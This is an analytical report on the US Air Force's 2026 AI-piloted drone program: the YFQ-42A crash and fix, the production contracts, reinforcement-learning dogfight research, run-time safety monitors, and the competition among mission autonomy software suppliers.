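At about 1 p.m. on 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff from a General Atomics-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. According to General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026), the company paused test flights the same day, and the jet was one of several YFQ-42As in the test program.

The aircraft was a total loss. A safety review traced the crash to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft", according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The center of gravity is the point at which an aircraft balances.

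Weight and balance matter so much because this kind of autopilot uses a method called inversion. Its software contains a mathematical model of how the jet responds to its controls, and it calculates backward from the movement the jet needs to make to the control positions that should produce it. If the model has the wrong weight or balance point, those positions will be wrong too, and the jet can turn too little or too much. Just after takeoff, there is very little height in which to recover. General Atomics' two statements don't explain exactly how the error brought the jet down.

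General Atomics has a very reliable autopilot, but it couldn't use it on the YFQ-42. Its president, David Alexander, said that the standard version had flown about 9.3 million hours on close to 700,000 flights, all on long-endurance drones that don't maneuver hard. A fighter's autopilot has to allow sharp turns without letting the jet overstress itself, and the limits change with speed. Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, quotes Alexander as saying in June that the new version had "only got like 43 flights". A company's long experience with drones doesn't prove that it can build an uncrewed fighter, because much of that experience doesn't carry over.

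General Atomics changed the software, and technical authorities approved the changes after a joint review with the Air Force. Ground testing continued throughout, and the YFQ-42A was flying again by 21 May.

In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Colonel Helfrich says the response "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". The idea is that the Air Force should risk losing prototypes during development so that it finds faults before the jets go to war. Testing quickly also gets the jets to combat units sooner, which reduces the risk of having to fight without them.

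The argument is good for this crash. The Air Force lost one of several prototypes and about six weeks of flying by one of its two designs. An exercise with operational airmen went ahead that week using the YFQ-44A. The fault would have been much worse in a fleet of 150 armed jets, because a fighter's weight and balance change whenever it burns fuel or fires a missile. The fix also seems to have worked. A YFQ-42A has since launched a missile from its bay, and in early December two YFQ-42As flew from Nevada to Florida with two YFQ-44As (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*).

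Still, "validates" is too strong. The Air Force showed that it could recover from a crash, but not that crashing was the quickest way to find the error. A few more weeks of simulation might have caught the error and saved the jet. Outsiders can't check this, and Helfrich, the official in charge of buying the jets, was judging his own policy.

There have also been too few flights to estimate the crash risk precisely. If the crash was one of the 43 flights that Alexander mentioned, and each flight was equally risky, the 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of a crash on any one flight runs from about 1 in 1,700 to about 1 in 8. The fix has presumably lowered the risk, but it would take hundreds of flights without a crash to show that the risk is low.

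Accepting test risk reduces operational risk only if the Air Force keeps testing until it has found the serious faults. It signed the FQ-42A production contract 27 days after General Atomics announced the return to flight, so some faults may turn up in jets already on the production line. That risk is reasonable for software faults, because the Air Force can send a correction to every aircraft, but a structural fault such as a cracked wing would be harder to fix.

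Helfrich's argument also works best for obvious faults, such as a bad autopilot that crashes the aircraft during testing. Software that chooses a poor way to approach an enemy may pass a test against a simulated target without anyone noticing the flaw, and the Air Force would then still carry the risk into combat.

The crash showed that a program can lose an uncrewed prototype with little delay if it has spare aircraft and a second builder. The same loss would delay a country with one design and two prototypes much longer.

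### Why the Air Force ordered both aircraft

On 17 June 2026 the Air Force gave both companies production contracts. Officials said this was four months ahead of schedule because the two designs were so well developed. TWZ's *USAF Orders Both General Atomics' FQ-42 And Anduril's FQ-44 Into Production* points out that development was still well underway, and takes the decision as a sign of how badly the service wants the jets. Both explanations are probably true, but a forecaster should be careful with the second, because a service in a hurry can sign early without the aircraft being ready any sooner.

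The four months may not lead to earlier deliveries either. The contracts cover the first three production batches, or lots, but Helfrich said the Air Force could pay for the first only once Congress had approved its fiscal 2027 budget. In early December, DefenseScoop still described that money as a request. But General Atomics said in June that manufacturing was already well underway, so the companies were not simply waiting for the money.

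In the reopened competition, Northrop Grumman offered a new design developed with its own money, but lost again. Helfrich said the Air Force had judged the bids on schedule, cost and performance, and on whether the companies could deliver more than 150 jets by the end of the decade. He also said the YFQ-42A crash had played no role. Leaving the crash out is defensible if the Air Force thought General Atomics had fixed the fault, but it is somewhat at odds with his view that the program learns from its failures.

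Officially, the Air Force chose both designs because both met its criteria, but it could still have picked the better one and avoided running two production lines. The contracts suggest one reason why it didn't. They don't fix how many jets each company will build, so the Air Force can order more from one if the other falls behind or raises its price. Helfrich said that this flexibility was deliberate. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the split will depend partly on how well each company delivers "capability at speed and scale". Helfrich intends to keep the three losing bidders out of Increment 1 for good, so the two winners are the only companies left competing to build its aircraft.

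The jets are also good at different things. Forecast International's *U.S. Air Force Taps Two Vendors to Build AI-Piloted Combat Drones* (2026) suggests that planners could use one as a missile carrier and the other as a stealthy sensor platform, depending on the mission. This is useful, but probably less so than having a second type to fly if the first is grounded. In April, one software error grounded every YFQ-42A for more than six weeks. If that happened during a war, an air force with only one type of CCA would have none to send.

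Buying two types of jet as insurance means the Air Force will need two sets of spare parts and two kinds of training for maintenance crews. The mission autonomy software, for which it chose three competing suppliers the same day, will also have to work on both.

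## Making software that can fly and fight

The two jets in production still need mission autonomy. Engineers can either write rules for what the jet should do in each situation or have a program learn by fighting huge numbers of practice battles in a simulator. Learned programs have had the most striking successes. One beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator in 2020, and in 2023 learned software flew a real F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed one. But CCAs carry long-range missiles and are supposed to fight in groups, and most work on learned software for that kind of fight is still in simulation.

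### How a program learns to dogfight

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and adjusts itself to score higher. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains how a Lockheed Martin team did this for a simulated F-16. The steps below follow the paper's account except for the last, which the team had not yet reached.

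1. The team starts with a simulator. Lockheed's ran on JSBSim, open-source software that models how an F-16 responds to its controls. A crash there costs only computing time.
2. Fifty times per simulated second, the program receives its observations: where its own jet is, how fast it is moving and which way it is pointing, and the same facts about its opponent.
3. A neural network turns those numbers into an action, meaning settings for the throttle and for the surfaces that steer the jet.
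4. The simulator works out what happens next, and a formula gives the program a reward. Training gradually changes the network so that it favors actions that led to higher rewards.
5. The opponents get harder. Lockheed's program began with easy, scripted ones. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added earlier versions of the program and imitations of rival teams' programs, and arranged more fights against the ones that gave it trouble. Practice against copies of itself, known as self-play, gives a program opponents that improve as it does.
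6. Engineers put the trained program in a real aircraft and check whether it flies as it did in the simulator.

In Lockheed's program, one network maneuvered for a safe position behind the opponent, one took aggressive shots and one took cautious shots. A fourth chose among them ten times a second. Each of the first three took up to a month to train, and a training run needed only one rented machine with eight graphics processors. A country copying this work would need very little computing, but it would need jets to test the result on.

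### How a bad reward produces bad flying

In the competition that Lockheed entered, a jet scored only while its opponent was in a narrow cone ahead of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. An untrained program almost never reaches that position by luck, so the score alone would give it nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress toward the position, and they can make mistakes in choosing these rewards.

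Here is a small reward function. It uses the competition's damage formula and simplified versions of two of Lockheed's other terms:

*reward per second = damage + closing − ground*

- *Damage* is (3,000 − d) / 2,500 while the opponent is in the cone, where d is the distance in feet.
- *Closing* is v / 500 while the jet is behind its opponent, where v is how fast the gap is shrinking, in feet per second.
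- *Ground* is 4 while the jet is below 1,300 feet, and otherwise zero.

The closing term is badly chosen. Suppose one point of damage destroys the opponent. A jet that closes from 3,000 feet to 1,000 feet, matches speed and shoots earns 4 points for closing and 1 for the kill, and then the fight is over. A jet that keeps charging until it draws level earns 6 points for closing, even if it never hits anything. It can then fly past without losing points, loop around and charge again. Training would favor charging, which in a real fight leaves the opponent behind the jet with a clear shot.

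Pope and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the closing term by a factor that shrinks as the aircraft get closer. The factor is one half at 2,900 feet and about 0.02 at 1,000 feet. With this factor, the whole charge earns about 0.8 points, less than the kill earns, and the last 1,000 feet earn 0.02 points instead of 2. They also added a penalty for getting too close.

The same fault turned up in real flights. Shield AI reports in *Autonomy for the World* that pilots in early tests found its software too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot. They suggested limiting the closing speed according to range, as pilots do, and the engineers built that limit into training. The company says precision and safety improved at once. The software had already passed its simulator tests, so it took pilots who knew how a gun attack should feel to spot the problem.

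Leaving out the helpful terms can also hurt performance. When Lockheed's team trained the fourth network on gun hits alone, without penalties for pointing the wrong way or flying too low, the program won 91 more fights than it lost out of 300. The version the team entered in the competition had a margin of 134. The two versions also differed slightly in training time, which may account for some of the gap.

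### From AlphaDogfight to a real F-16

DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition for dogfighting software, ended in August 2020. The Trials were a low-risk start to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program DARPA began in 2019 to build dogfighting AI that pilots would trust. Eight teams entered programs that ranged from hand-written rules to pure machine learning. Over three days the programs fought opponents supplied by the organizers, then each other, and the best four went into a knockout round. Heron Systems won and Lockheed came second. Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5–0, and Heron's won all five of its fights against a human.

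These wins were real, but the task was very artificial because the programs received the opponent's exact position. Lockheed's program took many of its shots head-on, and The Washington Times (2024) noted that the AI that swept its matches had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. The programs could also be fragile. Pope and colleagues found that the same network could win or lose the same fight depending on the model of graphics chip it ran on, because differences in the sixth decimal place built up over thousands of steps. They fixed this by cutting off the extra digits, but errors from a real radar are far larger.

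To test whether learned software could fly a real jet, DARPA used the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA had planned to try small aircraft first but saved a year or more by skipping that phase, according to its *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Over two weeks in December 2022, four developers flew their programs on the X-62A against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons. DARPA reported no major problems but some differences from the simulator. In the same two weeks, according to The Aviationist (2026), programs from a separate Air Force Research Laboratory project flew one-on-one fights beyond visual range, also against a simulated enemy.

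The ACE team made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over that period, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight (DefenseScoop, 2024). Line counts are a crude measure of work, but this one suggests that the programs needed a lot of fixing after they left the simulator.

The X-62A flew against a crewed F-16 in 2023, beginning with defensive maneuvers and moving on to nose-to-nose attacks. In those attacks, the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). If that was their combined speed, closing the remaining distance would have taken a little over a second. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but never had to during the dogfights.

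The flights showed that learned software can fly a real jet close to another one without the safety pilot stepping in. That result mattered more for CCA than whether the AI was the better fighter, which remains unclear because the Air Force and DARPA did not say which side won. Moving from the simulator wins of August 2020 to these flights took 37 months, even though a suitable test aircraft was already available.

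### Testbeds and research in 2026

Having only one X-62A limited how much the Air Force could test. Its VENOM program (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model) is converting ordinary F-16s into more testbeds. The first three arrived at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in April 2024, according to Shephard's *USAF's VENOM programme advances with modifications and autonomous testing*. The conversion includes a throttle that software can move, and the pilot can flip a switch to hand control to the AI or take it back.

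VENOM has run late. The title of Shephard's *USAF's F-16 to fly pilotless for first time in 2025* gives the original plan, although the jets carry pilots for safety. The modified F-16s began flying in June 2026, and an AI program first controlled one in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. That was almost three years after the X-62A dogfights. Modifying and testing the aircraft took much of that time, and faster progress in AI would not have sped up that work much.

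The X-62A team used those years to work on harder problems. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, criticized the X-62A for having no real-world combat sensors and not having faced uncooperative opponents. The Air Force addressed part of that criticism in April 2026 with a test called HAVE HEAT. An AI program used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A toward a T-38 jet trainer, as AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* describes. It completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. This is closer to a CCA's job than a dogfight is, because the software had to work from what a sensor could detect. The X-62A has not yet received the radar it needs to try the same thing with the main sensor used in long-range combat.

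DARPA's successor to ACE, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is meant to produce software for fights between several aircraft beyond visual range. It will use the VENOM F-16s first and an uncrewed jet later. General James Valpiani, then the program's manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and whether people can trust it (DARPA, 2026). In August 2026, Shephard's *US pushes AI-controlled F-16s towards multi-aircraft autonomous combat* reported a plan to expand from single jets to several between August 2027 and August 2028. The Air Force should have picked its main mission autonomy supplier by then, so AIR will probably influence later software updates more than the software the first CCA units receive.

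Academic research shows that moving from simulator to aircraft can still cause a lot of trouble. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a small drone that learned to intercept targets. Its first flights went badly, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the learned controller or the vision system was at fault. They replaced the target with a virtual one and continuously gave the drone its position. The controller then did well in six engagements with a stationary target and eight with a moving one, so the researchers turned their attention to the vision system. The CCA missile shots avoided the same difficulty because their targets were simulated.

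### Learned policies and hand-written rules

Engineers call the learned network a policy because it maps each situation to an action. The main alternative is to write the decision rules by hand, and one popular way to do this is a behavior tree, a branching list of checks that the software runs through many times a second. In *Increasing Modularity of UAV Control Systems using Computer Game Behavior Trees*, Ögren borrowed the idea from the software that controls opponents in video games. A simple tree for a CCA might first check for an incoming missile and evade if there is one, then check for an assigned target and approach it, and keep patrolling if there is neither. Each branch is separate, so engineers can replace the evasion branch without rewriting the patrol branch.

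Written rules are easier to check than a learned policy. If the jet does something strange, an engineer can find the rule responsible, and a commander can read in advance what the jet will do when it loses its data link. But someone has to think of each situation beforehand, and an enemy who works out the rules can exploit them. A learned policy can find tactics that nobody wrote down and can react smoothly to small changes. But its behavior is encoded in thousands or millions of numbers, so nobody can tell what it will do by reading them. Retraining it to fix one fault may introduce another.

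Most practical systems probably combine learned policies with written rules. Aurora Flight Sciences' AlphaDogfight entry combined learning with expert systems and written rules, according to Hussain, Gaudio and colleagues (2022). A natural division for CCA would be written rules for anything involving permission, such as when to ask to fire, and learned policies for fast maneuvering.

Very little is public about which methods the first CCAs use. Shield AI says it uses reinforcement learning "where appropriate", but not how much of the CCA version of Hivemind came from it. The makers of Sidekick and Lattice have not published a breakdown either. Good hand-written software could do everything the Air Force has described CCAs doing so far, such as patrolling an area or flying toward an assigned track, so a successful CCA flight isn't evidence that learned combat software is ready. The program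 also doesn't have to wait for such software, since it could field jets with simple hand-written tactics and add learned ones later.

### Clearing the software to fly

Engineers can't test every situation a jet might meet, so they build up evidence in stages. Shield AI began its process for the X-62A with simulation, where the company expected its simulated jet to win more than 90 percent of the fights it started with an advantage and to be destroyed in fewer than 10 percent of those it started on the defensive. The company then ran the software on real aircraft hardware on the ground before the final stage, supervised flight. The ground tests, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, catch faults that a pure simulation can miss, such as a computer that responds too slowly.

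Companies can also fly the software on a surrogate, a different aircraft that is cheaper or available sooner. In December 2025, Hivemind flew two of the US Navy's BQM-177A target drones over a test range in California, according to ASDNews' *Shield AI Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future CCA* (2026). It first flew that type in August, to check basic control. A surrogate flight can reveal bad decisions and poor coordination between jets, but not how the software will handle an aircraft with different limits.

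Even after all this, a learned policy may act dangerously in an untested situation. Run-time assurance is the main protection against that. A monitor watches the aircraft, and if the main software is about to break a safety limit, a simpler backup controller takes over. Engineers need to check only the monitor and the backup thoroughly, and don't have to repeat that work when they change the main software. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a case where the main controller was a human. In May 2016 an F-16 student passed out in a hard turn, and the jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

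The monitor has to switch control to the backup while the backup can still keep the jet from crossing the limit. Suppose the limit is a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, and a jet is diving at 45 degrees and 400 knots. The jet would lose roughly 1,000 feet in a pull-up at five times the force of gravity, so the backup must take over by 11,000 feet, or earlier if it first has to roll the jet upright.

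On the X-62A, the monitor checks more than 200 limits. If the jet approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot, according to The Air Current. This helps explain how the team could change so much software in 21 flights, since a bad change was unlikely to destroy the jet. But a CCA has no safety pilot, so its backup must be able to bring the aircraft home on its own.

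Run-time assurance also depends on an accurate model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that its guarantees fail if the real aircraft differs much from that model. Wrong weight and balance figures, like those that brought down the YFQ-42A, could cause errors in a monitor as well as an autopilot. Monitors also tend to take over too soon. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) calls existing designs overly conservative and offers a method that leaves the main software in control for longer. An early takeover wastes a few minutes in a test flight, but in combat it could interrupt a maneuver the jet needs to survive. An air force would therefore want looser limits in wartime than in testing, and would have less evidence that those limits are safe.

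The bigger gap is that a monitor can enforce only limits that someone can define precisely. It can keep a jet above a certain altitude or inside a boundary, but it has no simple way to detect that the jet is pursuing the wrong aircraft.

### Why winning a dogfight is weak evidence

The 2023 dogfights were a hard test of flying and an easy test of almost everything else that combat involves.

| | The 2023 dogfights | A long-range fight between groups |
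|---|---|---|
| Opponents | One, known to be the opponent | Several, possibly among friendly aircraft and airliners |
| Information | No jamming, and no need to find the opponent with combat sensors | Partial and delayed tracks, with an enemy trying to jam and deceive |
| Time from a decision to its result | Often seconds | Often a minute or more |
| What the simulator must get right | Mostly how the jets fly | Also the enemy's radars, missiles, jammers and tactics |

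Adding aircraft makes learning much harder. If four jets can each attack any of four enemies, there are 256 ways to assign the targets, without counting the choice of when to fire. The reward is also less informative. If a jet gets shot down, the cause may have been a turn it made a minute earlier or a missile that a teammate fired too soon, and the training program has to determine which decision was responsible. *BVR Sim* (2026), which introduces an open simulator for such fights, lists this problem alongside imperfect sensing and coordination between unlike aircraft. Li, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, got higher win rates than standard methods by making opponents gradually harder, but only in simulation.

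DARPA's official description of its AIR program lists real sensors, larger fights, changing conditions and deception as problems that research had "previously avoided".

Long-range combat may be easier than dogfighting in some ways. It demands less precise flying, and a conventional autopilot can handle the controls while learned software decides where to go and when to ask to shoot. *BVR Sim* divides the work similarly. This is a good reason to think that the additional skills needed for long-range combat won't require a completely new kind of software.

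The harder problem is knowing what to train against. The United States knows very well how an F-16 flies, because it has flown them for decades and can check the simulator against the jet. It knows much less about how a Chinese radar behaves under jamming or what Chinese pilots would do in a war. Lockheed Martin trained a missile-evading program for the X-62A on billions of simulated missions, and the program flew well in more than 100 test points. If the simulated missile turns differently from the real one, however, more simulated missions will only make the program better at evading the simulated missile. Air forces can reduce this risk with intelligence and with exercises against their own jammers and pilots, but much of the uncertainty will remain until a war.

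## Fitting competing mission software to the aircraft

The Air Force plans to choose its main supplier of mission autonomy by summer 2027, about a year after it ordered the aircraft. The gap delays an AI-piloted force only if the jets are finished before there is software they can fight with. That depends on how easily one company's mission autonomy fits another company's jet, and on how good the software is by the time the jets arrive.

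### Two purchases on two schedules

The Air Force started buying the aircraft and their mission software at about the same time. It chose two aircraft builders in April 2024 and five companies to work on mission autonomy that July, according to *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen* (Albon, 2024). In February 2026 it was planning production decisions on both that year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. It ordered the aircraft in June and signed software "production" contracts with six companies the same day, but put off choosing the main software supplier until 2027. The Air Force nominally kept to its plan, but a unit preparing for war needs to know which software it will get.

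Air forces usually let the company that builds a fighter control its software too. They then have to go back to that company for every change and accept its price and schedule. Buying the aircraft and software separately lets the Air Force drop a disappointing software supplier and keep the jets. But someone then has to make the software work with the aircraft, which is the purpose of A-GRA.

### What passes between the software and the jet

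A-GRA is a set of rules for how mission autonomy exchanges information with the rest of the system. A consortium that includes the Air Force developed it, along with a kit that software companies use to build their programs, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. The U.S. Air Force's briefing slides *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) show that the aircraft maker has to join the mission autonomy to its own flight autonomy.

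Here is a simplified picture of what mission autonomy has to exchange with everything around it.

| Connected to | Mission autonomy sends | Mission autonomy receives |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot or ground operator | Acceptance of a task, progress reports, requests to fire | Tasks, limits, permission to fire |
| Flight autonomy | The course, height and speed it wants | Position, speed, fuel, faults |
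| Sensors | Where to look | Tracks of other aircraft |
| Weapons | Orders to prepare and release a missile | Which missiles are ready |

A-GRA covers the connections to the operator and to flight autonomy, and related government standards cover much of the rest. Open Mission Systems lets companies plug in sensors and other equipment as replaceable modules (Open Arsenal's *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)*). The U.S. Air Force lists separate standards for weapons. Another standard defines the messages, so that a command or status report has the same meaning across every sensor, vehicle and program that uses the standard (U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026)).

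To see how this works, suppose an F-22 pilot wants a CCA to intercept an aircraft 80 nautical miles away. The numbers are invented.

1. The pilot selects the target on a tablet and orders an intercept. A data link carries the order to the CCA's mission autonomy, along with limits such as staying between 25,000 and 35,000 feet.
2. Mission autonomy checks that the jet has enough fuel and a working missile, then accepts the task. The pilot sees the reply on the tablet.
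3. Mission autonomy uses the target's track to work out a course. It asks flight autonomy for a heading of 070 degrees, a height of 30,000 feet and a speed of 480 knots.
4. Flight autonomy works out how to move the throttle and control surfaces to get there. It also keeps the jet within its physical limits, so a badly chosen request shouldn't break the aircraft.
5. The target is flying toward the CCA at 540 knots, so the gap closes by 17 nautical miles a minute. If the CCA can fire from 30 miles away, it will be in range in about three minutes. Mission autonomy keeps adjusting the course until then.
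6. Mission autonomy reports that the target is in range. The pilot authorizes the shot, and mission autonomy orders the release.

If the pilot had given the same task to the other type of CCA, mission autonomy could have sent flight autonomy the same request, because the mission software doesn't depend on how either jet moves its control surfaces. General Atomics' flight autonomy would move the FQ-42A's controls to reach the requested heading, and Anduril's would move the FQ-44A's. The FQ-42A would also have to open its bay doors before launching, but the release command could be the same.

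The savings from this arrangement grow with the number of aircraft and programs. Without a standard, fitting three programs to two jets takes six custom connections. With one, the five products each have to meet the standard once, so the saving is small. But if all six approved software companies wanted to fly on both current jets and six Increment 2 designs, they would need 48 custom connections without a standard, compared with 14 products that each meet it once.

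The two jets use a common set of messages but differ in how they turn and how they burn fuel, so a good intercept for one may be a poor one for the other. Mission autonomy software therefore needs an accurate model of each jet's performance, and engineers have to test the software on both jets.

The standard also limits the damage that a software update can do. The Air Force says in *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* that separating mission software from safety-critical systems allows quick updates "without impacting airworthiness". It therefore shouldn't have to prove again that the jet is safe to fly each time its tactics change. It still has to test the new tactics, because an airworthy jet can fly into airspace assigned to another aircraft.

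The Air Force made A-GRA public in late July 2026 (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*). This should help smaller American companies compete. It may also save other countries some design work, although the software on either side of the interface is much harder to produce than the interface itself.

### What the software has done in flight

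The Air Force paired Collins Aerospace's Sidekick with the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's Hivemind with the YFQ-44A for flight tests. Sidekick flew first, in early February 2026, taking commands from an operator on the ground. General Atomics, which makes the YFQ-42A, announced the result. The flight showed that its software and Collins's could stay connected for hours, but it showed little about how well Sidekick would fight. *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites a Collins spokesperson who said Sidekick had already flown on "three or four" types of aircraft during classified development.

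On 24 February, the YFQ-44A took off and flew itself to a chosen point, where Shield AI's Hivemind software took over for a series of test tasks. Anduril then switched the jet to its own program, Lattice, which repeated the tasks before the jet landed. Colonel Helfrich revealed the switch at a conference the next day, and Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026) describes the sequence. People had set the tasks in advance, and Hivemind also had to handle changes to the mission during the flight, according to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026).

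Helfrich said on a panel of officers that Sidekick and Hivemind had both behaved in the air as they had in simulation, though engineers were still learning to account for wind (Air & Space Forces Association, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, 2026). This is encouraging, but the tasks were basic. On the same panel, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Experimental Operations Unit, compared mission autonomy to a student pilot who first has to show they can stay in their airspace and avoid other aircraft.

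The switch from Hivemind to Lattice showed that one jet can run two companies' programs. A-GRA is also supposed to let one program run on both jets, but the evidence for that was weaker. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Sidekick and Hivemind had each flown aircraft from both Anduril and General Atomics. But in the same article, Ben Bradley, a retired Air Force pilot who works for Shield AI, said that the Air Force had paired Hivemind with Anduril for flight tests, and that Hivemind flew the General Atomics CCA in simulation because there wasn't enough time for flight tests.

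Hivemind has flown many other aircraft. According to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, it flew a combat patrol and maneuvers to engage a target on Northrop Grumman's Talon IQ, a jet used to test autonomy software, and the jet then switched back to Northrop's own program. So Hivemind could very likely fly an FQ-42A, but it's harder to say how soon it could fight well in one.

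The most demanding test came on 26 October 2026, when Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation. Comoglio (2026) reported the flight in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, based on Shield AI's account. According to Stassis, the jets also carried out tactics for fighting enemy aircraft beyond visual range. This was the first time CCAs had done either as a group, and it is much closer to their intended job than anything flown in February.

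The Air Force's rule for all CCAs would have required a human to approve any real missile launch. Who chose the tactics matters more for a forecast. If Hivemind decided which jet should approach which target, it was doing a large part of a flight leader's job. If an operator chose a maneuver and Hivemind flew it, the achievement was mainly in coordination. Shield AI's description fits either case, and the company has an interest in readers assuming that Hivemind chose the tactics.

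### Hours, weeks or months

Claims about how long it takes to fit new software to an aircraft range from hours to weeks. On Open Arsenal, the website for its standards, the Air Force promises swaps "in hours rather than months". Colonel John Dayton, who led the Air Force's work on such standards, said in August 2025 that the time needed to replace the interface a human uses had fallen from four months to under five hours (Taylor (2025), in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says*). That result came from a laboratory. Bradley told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Shield AI needs weeks to put Hivemind on a new aircraft. Shield AI also says its software got Honeywell Aerospace to autonomous flight in six weeks instead of 54 (Terrill (2026), in *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*).

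Anduril says its engineers and Shield AI's spent several months integrating Hivemind with the flight software of the YFQ-44A, an actual CCA, and testing the combination in simulation and on real hardware. This is the best estimate for a new pairing of mission software and aircraft because it comes from completed work. Anduril also had an incentive to make the work sound quick, so it probably took at least that long.

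These claims could all be true because they describe different jobs. Loading a program that engineers have already tested on the aircraft can take hours or less, as the switch in flight showed. Connecting a mature program to an unfamiliar aircraft may take weeks. Getting the two ready for a first flight took months, and making them good enough for combat will take longer.

### The contest to be the main supplier

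The June 2026 contracts let all six approved companies sell mission autonomy to the Air Force for six years. The Air Force is also paying Anduril, Collins and Shield AI to compete in the first of two six-month phases.

Helfrich said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* that after six months, the Air Force will measure how close each program has come to what initial operational capability requires. It will then keep one or two companies for another six months before choosing the main supplier. If the first six-month phase began when the Air Force announced the contracts, it ends in mid-December 2026.

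The Air Force can buy licenses from any of the six companies at any time, even after it picks a winner. Helfrich said it plans a large fly-off at the three-year point to decide whether to change supplier. Counting from June 2026, that would be in mid-2029, shortly before the Air Force is supposed to have its 150 jets, so the 150th jet may not use the software that wins in 2027.

Anduril's Lattice software shows how open the contest has been. In February the Air Force wasn't considering it for Increment 1, and Anduril was paying for its development. By June, Lattice was one of the three funded entries.

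Anduril is also in an awkward position because, as the maker of the FQ-44A, it has to help fit rival programs to its jet while competing against them with Lattice. It cooperated with Shield AI in February, and the public standard makes obstruction harder. But an aircraft maker knows things about its jet that no interface document contains, and the Air Force will have to make sure that Collins and Shield AI get that information. General Atomics has a milder version of the same problem, since it is in the pool but not in the funded contest.

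The U.S. Air Force says it will pay a company the full license fee only if the company delivers a combat capability that matches what operators say they need. This unusual payment scheme gives companies a strong reason to listen to operators and to keep improving the software after they win.

The fee could also reward software that is pleasant to use and predictable in training but loses badly in a war. It is supposed to reflect combat performance, but CCAs have no combat record, so for now operators will have to judge from exercises and simulations. They can tell whether a program is easy to direct and does what they asked, but will struggle to judge whether its tactics would work against Chinese fighters that nobody has fought.

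### The case for ordering the jets first

The main argument for ordering the jets first is that software is much quicker to replace than an aircraft. *Beyond the Airframe* (Bradley, 2026) says a hardware upgrade takes years, while a software upgrade built on a standard interface takes weeks. Bradley is selling software, but the basic point is hard to dispute. If the Air Force had waited until summer 2027 to order the jets, it would certainly have lost a year. Ordering first risks a delay too, but that delay may never happen because the factories need time to build the jets anyway.

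Choosing later will also let the Air Force compare another year of flights, and AI is improving so fast that a program picked in 2024 might already look dated.

Helfrich told the Air & Space Forces Association panel that he bristles when people ask whether mission autonomy will be ready on day one. The first version will be a "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version worth releasing, and the companies will keep improving it. This is a sensible way to develop software, but it also makes the schedule easier to meet, because the Air Force decides what counts as viable. A forecaster who hears in a few years that CCAs are operational should ask what the first version can do.

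### The case against

Installing software quickly helps only if good enough software exists. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI as routinely flying mock dogfights in 2026, with combat beyond visual range as the next step. The first CCAs are meant for long-range combat. They could start with simple tactics, but if software for harder ones takes until 2030, the Air Force may have 150 jets that can carry missiles forward and do little else without close direction.

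Improving the software could also be slower than its supporters hope. Jensen hopes airmen will be able to fly, report a problem, and get a corrected version the next morning, but he admitted that this "might be a little ways off". One obstacle is finding out why the software did something. After early demonstrations, engineers had to search through code for the reason, which Jensen said would never work in a pilots' debrief. He would like to question a large language model about the flight instead.

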